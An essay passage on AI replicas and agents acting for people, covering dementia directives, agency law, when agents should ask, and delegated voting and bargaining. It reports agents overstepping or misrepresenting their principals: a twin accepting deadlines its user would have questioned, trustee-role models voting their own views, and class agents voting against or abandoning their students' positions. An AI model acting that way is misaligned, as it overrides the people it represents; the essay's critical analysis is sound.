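Unlike an unconscious patient, a person with dementia often has present wishes to weigh against her earlier ones. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had known. She enjoyed her mystery novels, although her place in the book jumped from day to day. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. In this imagined case, she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

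Dworkin thought her doctors should follow the document, and he accepted that this would mean letting a cheerful woman die. He distinguished people's experiential interests in enjoying things from their critical interests in having their lives go well by their own standards. Margo can no longer think about what makes a life go well, but Dworkin thought that the standards she lived by are still hers, and that she had a right to decide, while she was still able to consider it, how her life would end.

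Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law and medical ethics, replied in 1995 that many people don't treat their lives as a story that needs the right ending, and more or less accept events as they happen. She added that someone who signs such a document knows little about what dementia will be like for her, and can't revise the document after discovering that she is content. Dresser also objected that it is the present Margo who would die, for the sake of values that no longer mean anything to her. Agnieszka Jaworska complicated both positions in 1999 by arguing that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, in the sense of thinking them worth caring about, long after they have lost the ability to plan. Their present wishes would then carry some of the authority that Dworkin gave only to the earlier self.

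A replica's answers would nearly always favor the earlier self's preferences, because the earlier self wrote the emails it is built from. Suppose Ruth wrote at 61 that she would rather die than live in a care home, but at 80 she lives in one and is content. Her replica's answers will reflect the horror she felt at 61. The builder could add recordings of Ruth at 80, but she will have produced far less text at that age, and the recordings would not settle which preference should win. A personal parliament wouldn't settle it either, because the builder would have to decide how many seats to give each age.

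Dresser seems right about the antibiotics. The burden of following the old document falls entirely on someone who is enjoying her life and doesn't recognise ever having agreed to it. Dworkin's view is more persuasive when the later self has no wish either way, for example about who should speak at her funeral. In those cases, her family needs a record of the earlier Ruth.

### The best interpretation of will and preferences

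International disability law gives present wishes more weight than substituted judgement does. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires governments to give them the support they need to exercise it. In a 2014 interpretation of the article, the committee that monitors the treaty said that if significant efforts have failed to establish what a person wants, decisions must follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests.

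Supporters first have to try to communicate with the person, using simpler language, pictures, more time, or help from someone who knows what the person's gestures mean. They may interpret the person's preferences, with or without a replica, only if this fails. A care home that consulted a replica because it was quicker than talking to Ruth would violate the standard even if the replica's answer was right. If communication fails, her emails are part of the evidence, along with what she reaches for and pushes away.

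Governments disagree about how far Article 12 goes. The committee says the article requires them to abolish substitute decision-making, but several countries declared when they ratified the treaty that they would keep some of it. The psychiatrist George Szmukler also points out that a person's will and preferences can conflict. He takes "will" to mean someone's deeper and more lasting commitments and "preferences" to mean what they are inclined to do now. A man in a manic episode who is giving away his savings has a clear preference that conflicts with his will. On this reading, the standard raises the same problem as the cases of Frankfurt's smoker and Dworkin's Margo. The committee also endorses planning in advance, so both sides in Margo's case could cite the committee.

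### Acting for someone who can decide

The real Ruth is well and can speak for herself, so a personal agent needs her permission. Agency law, which governs acting on someone else's behalf, already distinguishes permission from prediction. The rules below follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law.

Suppose Ruth tells her agent to find a flat in Porto and rent it for a month. The agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes she wants, given what she has said or done. It can use her emails to interpret the instruction, for instance to learn that she can't manage stairs, but not as a substitute for an instruction. If she had said nothing about renting, the agent would have no actual authority to take the flat, even if it were 99% sure she would like it.

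Apparent authority depends on what the other party reasonably believes. If Ruth tells the landlord that her assistant handles her travel, and the assistant then signs a six-month lease, she may be bound even though she had privately set a one-month limit. The landlord's belief must come from something Ruth did, not just from the assistant's claim to speak for her.

Ruth can also approve the lease afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If she knows the important facts and accepts the lease, or moves in and behaves as if it were hers, the law treats it as authorised from the start. Ratification suits personal agents badly because a person who receives forty notifications a day may let one pass without reading it, and others may then take her silence for consent.

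Ruth can withdraw an agent's authority at any time, but a landlord who has been dealing with the agent can keep relying on its apparent authority until he has reason to think the authority has ended. At common law, the agent's authority would also end once the agent had notice that Ruth had lost the capacity to decide. Legislators created durable powers of attorney so that a chosen person could keep acting after that. Without one, software that Ruth had set up to help her would lose its legal basis for acting just after her stroke, when she most needed somebody to act.

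The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent. For Ruth this may be worse than having a human agent. A person who signs without authority can owe the landlord compensation, but software has nothing to pay with, so the landlord will seek compensation from Ruth or the company that supplied the software. Air Canada tried to avoid this kind of liability in 2024 by arguing that a chatbot which had misinformed a passenger about fares was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

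### Proving what the person authorised

The landlord can't see what Ruth told her software. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes a remedy. It builds on the protocols that let someone sign in to a website with a Google account, or let an app read a calendar without learning the password. One digital credential identifies Ruth, and another identifies the agent. Ruth signs a third, the delegation credential, which links the two and states what the agent may do and for how long. The landlord's system checks all three before it accepts a booking.

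This replaces much of the guesswork in apparent authority with a check. It would also leave a record for later disputes and make revocation quicker, because a cancelled credential stops working wherever services check for it. South and colleagues suggest that software could translate a person's ordinary instructions into precise permissions for them to review. But Ruth's permission will still be broader than her wishes. If she authorises any flat under €900 a month, a six-month lease on a basement beside a nightclub passes every check.

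*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes an authorisation gap, in which a system acts within a broad category of permission but does something the person would not have endorsed in context. In its example, the AI version of a designer named Maya commits her to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated directly. The paper recommends limiting authority to a purpose and making it open to inspection and revocable, so that permission to draft Maya's emails does not become permission to accept contracts.

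They also describe two problems of attribution. A source gap arises when the recipient can't tell whether a message came from Maya, from her twin, or from Maya using the twin to help her write. An interpretation gap arises when people take the twin's tone or decision as evidence of what Maya thinks. A signed credential can close the source gap but may widen the interpretation gap, because proof of Maya's permission makes a message look even more like her considered view. The interpretation gap also widens as the system imitates her more faithfully. An ordinary booking program that chose the basement flat would annoy Ruth, but nobody would conclude that she liked nightclubs.

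A system with no authority can still have a lot of influence. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine a clinic that tests possible treatments on a model of a patient called Diego. The model never sends a message or makes a payment, but Diego's therapist may trust its prediction over what he says. Credentials don't prevent this, because the model takes no action that would require them.

### What people say they would delegate

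Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults how much of various tasks they would want an AI agent to do if it could do them all. Each person judged one task from each of nine areas of life. In 15% of answers, people wanted the agent to do the whole task, and in 16% they wanted it to do none of it. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, 1.51.

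People who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more, and this was by far the strongest association. Those who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted it to do less. Privacy concerns made no measurable difference after the researchers accounted for the other factors. On average, participants trusted an AI agent alone (3.02 out of 5) less than a human worker (3.41) or a team of human and AI (3.43).

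Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. Participants' written answers support this less clearly than their ratings do. In about 48% of the answers, people asked the agent to carry out the task, and in 66% they asked for help or collaboration, but in only 8.8% did they explicitly keep a right to review, approve or override. Some people may have taken that right for granted or not thought of it. The sample also leans towards enthusiasts, because everyone in it had used AI before and 62% felt positive about it. The tasks were also hypothetical.

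The categories are also too broad to serve as permissions. Travel is the area people most want to hand over, but it covers both train tickets for a weekend and the flight that would begin Ruth's year in Portugal.

### When to ask

Even for actions Ruth has permitted, the agent has to choose between acting and checking with her first. In 1999, Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, published a rule for this kind of choice, designed for a program that read people's email and offered to schedule their meetings. A simple version needs four numbers. Let *p* be the probability that Ruth wants the action, *G* what she gains from it if she does, *L* what she loses from it if she doesn't, and *c* what she loses by being interrupted. Assume that once she has answered, the agent can do whatever she wants, and that this is also worth *G*.

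- Acting without asking is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average.
- Asking first is worth *G* − *c*.

The agent should act unasked only if the first is greater, which simplifies to

(1 − *p*)(*G* + *L*) < *c*.

The left side is the expected harm from a mistake. When the agent is wrong, Ruth suffers the loss and also misses the gain she would have had if it had asked.

Suppose the agent is 95% sure, the gain is 10 and the loss from an interruption is 2. If the loss from mistakenly confirming a dental appointment would be 10, the left side is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the agent should go ahead. If the loss from mistakenly cancelling her breakdown cover would be 40, the left side is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, so it should ask. With these figures, the answer changes when the loss from a mistake is 30. The agent would have to be more than 96% sure to cancel the cover without asking.

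If Ruth's "no" merely stops the action and produces nothing better, asking is worth only *pG* − *c*, and the condition becomes (1 − *p*)*L* < *c*. Acting and asking are then exactly tied in the breakdown cover case. When *c* is greater than *G*, the agent should never ask. It should act if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, and otherwise leave the matter alone.

The numbers are hard to get right. The agent estimates *p* itself, so it will ask too rarely if it overrates its own accuracy. A fixed list, such as Claude Duet's requirement of approval for every message and payment, is cruder but doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. The burden of asking also varies. By the thirtieth request of the day, Ruth may be tapping "approve" without reading, in which case the agent interrupts her and learns nothing. It could save small questions and ask them together in the evening. The provider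 may also prefer a product that gets a lot done, which gives it a reason to set *c* too high.

The formula leaves out losses to other people, such as the landlord who turns away another tenant. It also treats each action separately, although mistakes can add up. An agent that acts on a hundred matters at 95% confidence will get about five wrong, and five small mistakes with the same friend could end the friendship.

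### The value of deciding for oneself

The formula's most serious omission is clearest when the agent is never wrong. If *p* is 1, the left side is zero, which implies that the agent should never ask Ruth anything. It would book the flights to Porto, rent out the house and tell her daughter. Ruth would have good reason to be furious, even though the agent made the choices she would have made.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives two reasons why people want to choose for themselves even when someone else would choose just as well. First, some choices get their meaning from the person who makes them. A man wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, even if a friend would find one she liked more, because the friend's choice would express less of the husband's feelings for her. Second, choosing for oneself shows one's standing as a competent adult. When others decide what an adult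 would normally settle for herself, they treat her as incompetent, however well they decide. Both reasons apply to Ruth. Moving near her daughter would mean something different to them both if a program had arranged it.

There is some experimental evidence that people value control for its own sake. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz reported in 2014 that most participants in a laboratory study would give up more money to keep the right to make a decision than the right could earn them. The stakes were small, and the decisions had none of the personal meaning that Scanlon describes, so the effect may be larger outside the laboratory.

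The formula can include this. Let *V* be what it is worth to Ruth to make the decision herself. The agent should then act unasked only if

(1 − *p*)(*G* + *L*) + *V* < *c*.

Now even a perfect predictor has to ask whenever *V* is greater than *c*. For Portugal, *V* is surely far greater than *c*. For her breakdown cover it may be close to zero, and for some chores it is negative, because she would pay not to think about them. Better prediction therefore justifies handing over more of the chores, but not the decisions she wants to make herself.

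*V* also differs between people. One widow might be glad for someone else to choose the flat, and another might regard choosing it as the start of her new life. A replica could try to predict which kind of person Ruth is, but if it got this wrong, it would take the decision from her before she knew there was one to make. The replica's builder should ask Ruth at the start which decisions she wants to keep. This takes one conversation, and she can add to the list later.

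## Speaking for the person in votes, negotiations and group deliberation

Other people share in some of the decisions Ruth might hand over. Suppose she does spend the year in Porto. Her house is one of five on a private road, and the owners vote on matters such as resurfacing, parking and whether to allow holiday lets. She leaves a replica to take part in her place. The neighbours want different things, and the result will bind them too, so they can also ask what gives the replica the right to a say.

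### Delegates and trustees

A representative can act as a delegate, who follows the expressed wishes of the people they represent, or as a trustee, who judges what serves those people's interests even if they would have voted the other way. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in a 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol, saying that a representative "owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". He gave up the seat in 1780 when it became clear that the voters would not re-elect him.

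The political theorist Hanna Pitkin gave the best-known analysis of the dispute in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She described representing people as making them present in some sense although they are literally absent. She thought each side was partly right. A representative who constantly ignores what people want does not make them present in the decision at all, while one who exercises no judgement is only carrying a message. Pitkin concluded that a representative should act in people's interests while staying responsive to them. These two aims should not normally conflict, and when they do, the representative owes an explanation.

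Ruth has always told her neighbours that she opposes holiday lets because of the noise. The owners vote on them in the same week that the tenant in her own house gives notice, and only holidaymakers would rent it immediately. Her replica would vote against holiday lets if it acted as a delegate, but as a trustee it might vote for them because she needs the rent. If the replica can reach her, it should tell her about the conflict and ask how to vote. It needs to be given one of these two roles mainly for votes where nobody can ask her in time, or when there are so many votes that she would stop reading the questions.

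### Simulating both roles

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models vote in each role and compared the results. They used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans and collected policy proposals for these people to vote on. Experts broadly agree about five of the topics: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. The other proposals, on topics such as immigration and the minimum wage, divide people according to their values.

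For the delegate role, the model read a biography and predicted that person's vote. For the trustee role, it estimated how well off the person would be after a "yes" and after a "no", on a scale from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. The researchers then calculated a total for each option:

*U* = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + α³*u*₃ + α⁴*u*₄ + α⁵*u*₅

Here *u*₀ is the score for the first five years, *u*₅ is the score for the last five, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The vote went to the option with the higher total. Suppose a driver would score 30, 40, 60, 70, 70 and 70 with a carbon tax, and 50 in every period without one. The tax wins 340 to 300 if α is 1, but loses about 80 to 98 if α is 0.5. The researchers also tried a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term score.

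Each of the four models also gave its own view of every proposal, without a biography. On the contested proposals, delegate votes agreed with the model's own view 57% to 65% of the time, depending on the model. Trustee votes that gave heavy weight to the long term agreed with it 72% to 83% of the time. Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92%. The shift varied widely between groups of imaginary voters.

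| Imaginary voters | Delegate votes that match the model's own view (%) | Trustee votes that match it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19 | 62 |
| Independents | 78 | 81 |
| Democrats | 92 | 86 |
| Income under $50,000 | 54 | 76 |
| Income over $100,000 | 73 | 78 |

On the topics where experts agree, the trustee role mostly moved votes towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republicans' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. The exception was GPT-4o mini, the smallest OpenAI model, whose agreement with the experts on tariffs fell from 64% to 3%. Fulay and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off, because delegates preserve people's own views, while trustees make better-informed choices but introduce the model's bias.

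The trade-off may be worse than this, because the experiment can't show whether the trustee votes reflected knowledge about the voter's interests or just the model's opinions. Every model already held the experts' view on all five topics where experts agree, so a model that ignored the biographies and voted its own opinion would have matched the experts perfectly. A better test would use questions on which experts agree and the model is wrong. The voters were also invented, so nobody could ask the Republican voter whether the vote for more immigration had served him.

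A replica acting as Ruth's trustee needs an accurate record of her and some way to show that its judgement about her interests differs from what the model would recommend to anybody. Until someone can show this, the delegate role seems the better default for votes: the replica follows Ruth's expressed wishes and abstains when she has expressed none.

### Reaching the outcome the person would have reached

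Most tests of replicas count how many of the person's answers the replica matches. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the wrong measure for a stand-in that takes part in a group. It is too strict about differences in wording, many of which don't affect what the group decides, and too lenient about small differences early in a discussion, which can grow as other people respond to them.

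They propose to judge stand-ins by where the group ends up. Write π\* for the way the real participants behave, and π̃ for the way the group behaves when stand-ins replace some or all of them. Let τ be a decision procedure, such as a majority vote after a discussion, and let *Q* be a function that scores how good each final outcome ω is for each participant. The stand-ins' score is then

max over τ and *Q* of *L*( E[*Q*(ω)] under π\* and τ , E[*Q*(ω)] under π̃ and τ ),

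where E is the average over the outcomes that might result and *L* measures the gap between the two averages. A score of zero means that the participants can expect to do exactly as well as if everyone had taken part in person. The maximum means that the stand-ins must pass under the least favourable procedure in whatever range the designer considers.

Ruth's road shows how this differs from matching her answers. Suppose the owners decide ten motions by simple majority. On nine of them, the other four households split 4–0 or 3–1, so Ruth's vote can't change the result. On holiday lets, they split 2–2. One replica votes as she would on those nine but gets holiday lets wrong. It matches 90% of her answers but changes the only result that depended on her vote. Another replica gets holiday lets right and four of the other motions wrong. It matches only 60% of her answers, yet all ten results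 are the same as if she had voted herself.

A replica can give every answer the person would give and still change the outcome. In the vote on parking, three of the other four households oppose Ruth. In person, she might describe how parked cars delayed the ambulance that came for her husband, and one of the three might change sides, which would give her a majority. If a replica casts her vote but doesn't tell the story, she loses that chance to persuade them.

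The definition has gaps. It doesn't count harm to Ruth's reputation unless the designer includes her reputation in the outcome, yet the minutes will record four votes she would never have cast, and her neighbours may hold them against her. The score also depends on the choice of procedures. If the chair always disregards a lone objector, any replica of a lone objector gets a perfect score under that chair, however badly it represents her. Taking the maximum over several procedures helps only if a lone objection could change the outcome under at least one of them.

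Jarrett and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in their experiment. They used records of 1,662 discussions in which groups of three to five people in Britain wrote opinions on a political question and critiqued a draft consensus statement, which an AI mediator then revised. The researchers trained models on the critiques of 1,828 participants and had them write critiques for 462 others. When the models' critiques replaced one person's, or the whole group's, the revised statement would have pleased the participants about as much as the original revision, according to a model that predicts agreement. Critiques from untrained models made the revised statement clearly worse.

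Another measure used a language model to compare the revised statements. By that measure, replacing a single critique made little difference, whichever model wrote the replacement. The researchers had noticed that the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. With such a mediator, a model that poorly represents someone with unusual views does no measurable harm, because the mediator would have disregarded the person's own critique too.

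The test was also fairly easy, because the models wrote only the critique and had first read the opinion the person had written on the same question. Nobody asked the participants whether they accepted the result. Jarrett and colleagues intend such stand-ins for trying out decision procedures in simulation, and say they are not advocating them as substitutes for people in real decisions.

### Habermolt

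Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) went further in *HABERMOLT*, opening a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users in a five-part process. By the time of their report, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

1. The agent interviews the user about their views and decides what is worth recording.
2. It keeps these notes in a memory, a plain text document that it uses in every deliberation it joins.
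3. On a schedule that the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those on which it judges that it knows enough, and writes a short opinion for the user. The user may not even know that the deliberation exists. Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them on that topic.
4. Agents can propose statements for the whole group to adopt, and each agent ranks all the proposals. The website picks a winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs.
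5. Users can edit the memory, the opinions and the rankings at any time, and the website then recalculates the winner. Each week it emails users the recent action that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

The deliberation has no fixed rounds, so a new statement can arrive after most agents have ranked the others. The website then places it in the middle of each existing ranking until that agent next checks the deliberation. This keeps the process moving, but until then the winner depends partly on placements that no user or agent chose.

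Low and colleagues wanted to know whether agents working from memory alone represent their users as well as agents that have just interviewed them about the topic. As a rough check, they measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were. Software converted each opinion into a list of numbers reflecting its content, and two opinions scored close to 1 if their lists pointed in nearly the same direction. The average similarity was 0.745 for the 766 opinions written from memory and 0.649 for the 33 that followed a topic interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is".

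Agents with longer memories of their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's (a correlation of 0.15). Another 107 opinions, from agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, had an average similarity of 0.747. Low and colleagues suspect that language models tend to converge on such topics, and that an agent's opinion may therefore depend more on the model than on the user.

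This would fit the drift towards the underlying model's answers that Peng and colleagues found in replicas, but similarity is only indirect evidence of misrepresentation. Users of the same website may actually agree with one another, and two opinions can use the same vocabulary to reach opposite conclusions. Low and colleagues think the make-up of the user population alone can't explain the gap between the two groups of opinions. But people who sit through an interview about a topic have usually chosen it, and they may hold stronger or more unusual views than users whose agents came across it by chance. Diverse opinions aren't necessarily accurate either, since an agent that invented a random view for each user would also produce them. With only 33 opinions in the interview group, a few talkative users could account for much of the difference.

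The identical openings are harder to explain away, because 36 people are very unlikely to have started with the same phrase. The researchers could still learn much more by asking some users to write their own opinion before seeing the agent's, and then comparing the two. They could make this comparison separately for agents with and without a topic interview.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing the group's final statement in ten deliberations. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the users' views, as their agents had recorded them, and how easily a policymaker could act on it. The website's own method did best on representation, beating a simple one-step summary in 62% of comparisons according to one judge and 93% according to the other. But its statements were vague and scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for ease of action. Summaries from a model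 told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

They conclude that a statement can't be close to everyone's views and also commit to a definite plan. This is plausible, since naming a deadline or a budget gives people something to object to. The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion, though. One judge preferred the specific summary to the simple one in 26% of comparisons and the other judge did in 87%, and no user rated any of the statements.

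Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the website's own system, only 8 had ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied or may never have looked, so the low rate of correction can't be taken as approval. When a user does correct an opinion, the change usually reaches the agent's memory and affects its later opinions, but it doesn't correct similar mistakes in past deliberations.

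In a later essay, *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys acknowledge that the interview itself can change the result. A parent will lean towards banning social media for under-15s if the agent asks about children's mental health online, but against a ban if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Low and Duys also admit that someone could gain influence by sending several agents, or by giving one agent a more extreme position than they really hold.

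### Agents that legislate and bargain

Habermolt's agents rank statements but don't make deals. Students in a Stanford business school class tried both voting and vote-trading, as their teachers describe in Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*. About thirty undergraduates first voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing what the answers were for. A week later, each student trained an agent by talking to it about how they would vote, and the teachers had the agents vote on the same proposals.

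The agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The teachers don't say how well an agent would have done by always predicting the class's most popular answer. Two agents matched all ten votes. One of their students had told her agent to ask the questions it thought she would find hardest, and the other had told his to argue with his answers. The two perfect scores are thin evidence for these methods, though the methods sound sensible. If all thirty agents had been equally good, with a 62% chance of matching each vote, about 3% of such classes would have two or more perfect scores. Perfect scores would be more common if some agents were better than others, but an agent could do better simply because its student was more predictable.

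The agents then voted on the three most divisive proposals. Each agent had 100 tokens to buy and sell votes, and students could watch but not intervene. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the proceeds on the other two, and the student said he would have wanted this. Another voted against its student on every proposal without giving a clear reason. A third changed sides on the proposal its student cared about most, and she suspected she hadn't given it enough personality to defend her position under pressure. Many agents bought votes that would have gone their way anyway.

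The teachers concluded that agents need information on how strongly people hold their views, what they would trade away and what they would never accept. Missing information about intensity also made the scores in a personal parliament hard to interpret, but here a mistake loses the student her vote. Ruth's replica could be told that she opposes both holiday lets and more parking and still make a terrible bargain if it wasn't told that she would accept the lets to stop the parking. The results also depend heavily on the set-up, because the tokens were worthless outside the game and the class ran it only once.

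In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents also bargained over real goods, buying and selling employees' belongings without anyone having to approve a deal before it went through. Free Systems reports that 69 employees took part and that the agents made 186 deals worth roughly $4,000 in total. Anthropic ran four versions of the market. In two, every participant's agent was based on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

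VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that people with agents running Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. They also earned $2.68 more when they sold an item and paid $2.45 less when they bought one. These price differences were more than a tenth of the average deal, which was worth a little over $20. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent got $38 for the same one.

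PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that participants were broadly satisfied and that 46% said they would pay for such a service. Anthropic told them only afterwards which model had represented them. Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an agent bargained well, because a seller who gets $38 for a broken bicycle doesn't know that another agent would have got $65. The participants were also colleagues at an AI company trading small items, and would probably have been more watchful if they had been selling a house.

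Better models may not remove the differences in how well people do when agents bargain for them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which the results of delegated bargaining still varied substantially with the person being represented. Someone who knows what to tell an agent may do well even with an ordinary one.

### The case for political proxies

In a 2018 talk, César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies economies and societies, proposed that citizens should have software agents that vote for them on legislation. He and his colleagues call this augmented democracy. Each citizen would have their own agent, built from their preferences and under their control, rather than one AI politician that listens to everybody. In 2024, his group trained language models on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to predict how individuals would judge policies.

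Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes a model of government in which every citizen would have an agent that reflects their ethical and political views, and the agents would vote on every proposed law. Citizens could decide how much freedom to give their agents and step in on any issue. She argues that direct democracy has been impossible because nobody can read and vote on every law, and that agents could take over this work.

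The most practical argument for proxies is in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from a book by security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders. Schneier and Sanders point out that voters now give their representatives very little information. An election offers a choice between a few bundles of policies, and a ballot measure offers yes or no. A popular idea can fail because of its wording and not come up again for years. Through proxies, voters could respond to hundreds of detailed questions. A proxy unsure of its owner's view would ask, and the owner could test the proxy by comparing its guesses with their own answers.

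Schneier and Sanders also think proxies could make politics fairer. Poorer citizens often vote less, and electoral districts can leave a minority without a representative it would have chosen. If everyone had an equally good proxy, both problems might shrink. Proxies might even speak for children or future generations, although nobody could check a proxy against the wishes of people who don't exist yet.

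The proposals are weakest on power and secrecy. Lavi recognizes that only a powerful government could build her system, and that the system would then take power away from that government. She thinks it is worth trying, even though the chance of success may be tiny, because she believes present politics is heading for disaster. On privacy, she suggests that people care less than they used to about hiding their political views, and that they would have less to fear once power was widely shared. She overlooks that the secret ballot also protects people from employers, landlords and relatives, and makes votes hard to buy because the buyer can't check how the seller voted. A replica that can predict how Ruth would vote on anything would be very useful to someone who wanted to pressure her.

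### What citizens would lose

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that democracy has value beyond accurately measuring what people want. They name six values: citizens' equal standing, their control over those who govern them, participation in public life, reconciling people to results they dislike, changing one another's minds, and pooling what different people know. Even granting, for the sake of argument, that AI proxies might follow citizens' preferences better than politicians do, they think proxies would damage several of these values.

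One of Lazar and Manuali's concerns is how losers come to accept defeat. People who watch a fair vote and lose can see why they lost. When a language model writes a consensus statement instead, they can't, because nobody can reproduce or inspect how it weighed their views. Lazar and Manuali extend this objection to proxies, but it only partly applies to them. If five proxies vote by simple majority, anyone can check the count, but nobody can inspect how each proxy chose its vote. If holiday lets win by one vote, a neighbour on the losing side can't tell whether Ruth wanted them or her replica made a mistake.

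Their other objections concern the effect on citizens who no longer take part themselves. People don't learn to be good citizens if they leave politics to software. Proxies also treat people's preferences as fixed, and although a designer could update the proxies more often, this wouldn't replace meeting someone who disagrees and coming to see their side. Schneier and Sanders similarly fear that people could lose the ability to govern themselves, and might adopt the proxy's version of their views in place of their own convictions.

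Lazar and Manuali also doubt that proxies would pool knowledge as well as people do. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that the majority of a large group is very likely to be right if each voter is right more often than not and the voters' mistakes are independent. But extra votes add nothing if a single model casts them all and makes the same mistakes in each, as in a personal parliament. The similarity of the opinions on Habermolt is a small sign that this could happen, although proxies that knew their owners well would keep much of the variety in people's opinions.

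In *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, a workshop draft, Pressly (2026) argues that an AI agent couldn't be a partner in democratic deliberation even if it were patient, well informed and free to use. When citizens argue about a law, each can imagine having been born in the other's position, and both will have to obey the result. A program isn't subject to the law in this way. Its user can also summon or delete it, while it has no such power over the user. Pressly concludes that citizens can exchange reasons with an AI agent but can't relate to it as an equal.

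He is writing about AI agents that citizens talk to, not about proxies. A defender of proxies could answer that Ruth's neighbours are really dealing with Ruth, who will have to live with the result. If she sent the meeting a letter from Porto, nobody would object that a letter can't obey the law. This reply works when the replica says what Ruth has told it to say, but it fails when a neighbour tries to change her mind. If he persuades the replica that holiday lets would keep the village shop open, it can change her vote even though Ruth herself remains unpersuaded and may not know that anyone tried.

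The strength of the participation argument depends on what would happen without the proxy. Low and Duys say they want agents for settings where people would otherwise have no voice, such as a tenants' committee deciding whether to approve a rent increase. If nobody would have consulted Ruth anyway, using a replica doesn't cost her a civic habit. But organisers may find it convenient that her replica is always available. A council that can collect ten thousand opinions overnight has less reason to hold a public meeting, and could present the agents' opinions as evidence that it had consulted widely. Low and colleagues warn of this themselves, and note that the people the agents misrepresent might never find out.

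### Legitimate for Ruth and legitimate for her neighbours

Much of this dispute becomes clearer if we separate Ruth's possible complaints from her neighbours'. A representative is legitimate towards Ruth if she authorised it, it stays within what she allowed, and she can withdraw that authority. Agency law deals mostly with this relationship. The group's decision also has to be legitimate towards everyone it binds. Her neighbours can reasonably ask whether they agreed to let software take part, whether each household has an equal say, and whether anyone can check the votes.

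A replica can satisfy Ruth and still wrong her neighbours. If it trades her vote on resurfacing for a neighbour's vote on parking, Ruth may be delighted, while the other owners object that they never agreed to allow vote trading. Ruth can also be wronged even when the neighbours follow their own rule. If all five households agree to let replicas vote, and Ruth's daughter then sets one up for her mother without asking, Ruth has every right to complain.

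Better prediction helps only a little with either complaint. Low and Duys accept that better prediction doesn't give an agent a mandate, and Ruth's neighbours would have no way to check even a perfect prediction of her vote.

Owners' associations already have a practice that meets both demands. An absent owner signs a form that appoints someone to vote for her, often with instructions for each motion. The owner has given permission, and the others know the rule and can inspect the form. A replica that delivers Ruth's written instruction on holiday lets is close to this practice, and her neighbours have little reason to refuse it. If it instead predicts her vote on a motion she has never heard of, her neighbours would have to accept a guess as a vote. The owners could reasonably allow the first use and forbid the second, or let the replica speak but not vote on motions Ruth has never heard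 of.

Sometimes nobody authorises the representative. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies chatbots that answer a contested question by consulting simulated people. From a pool of perhaps 1,000 simulations, software picks about ten so that each large group with a shared outlook gets roughly its fair share of the answers. This seems acceptable for a chatbot because its answer binds no one. If a government passed a law on the advice of the same ten simulations, nobody, including the people they were based on, would have agreed to it.

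### When some people have better representatives

Equal numbers of votes don't give people an equal say if some replicas are more accurate than others. Suppose a town has two districts of 100 voters each, and a proposal is favoured by 60 and opposed by 40 in the first, and favoured by 38 and opposed by 62 in the second. If everyone voted in person, the proposal would fail by 98 to 102.

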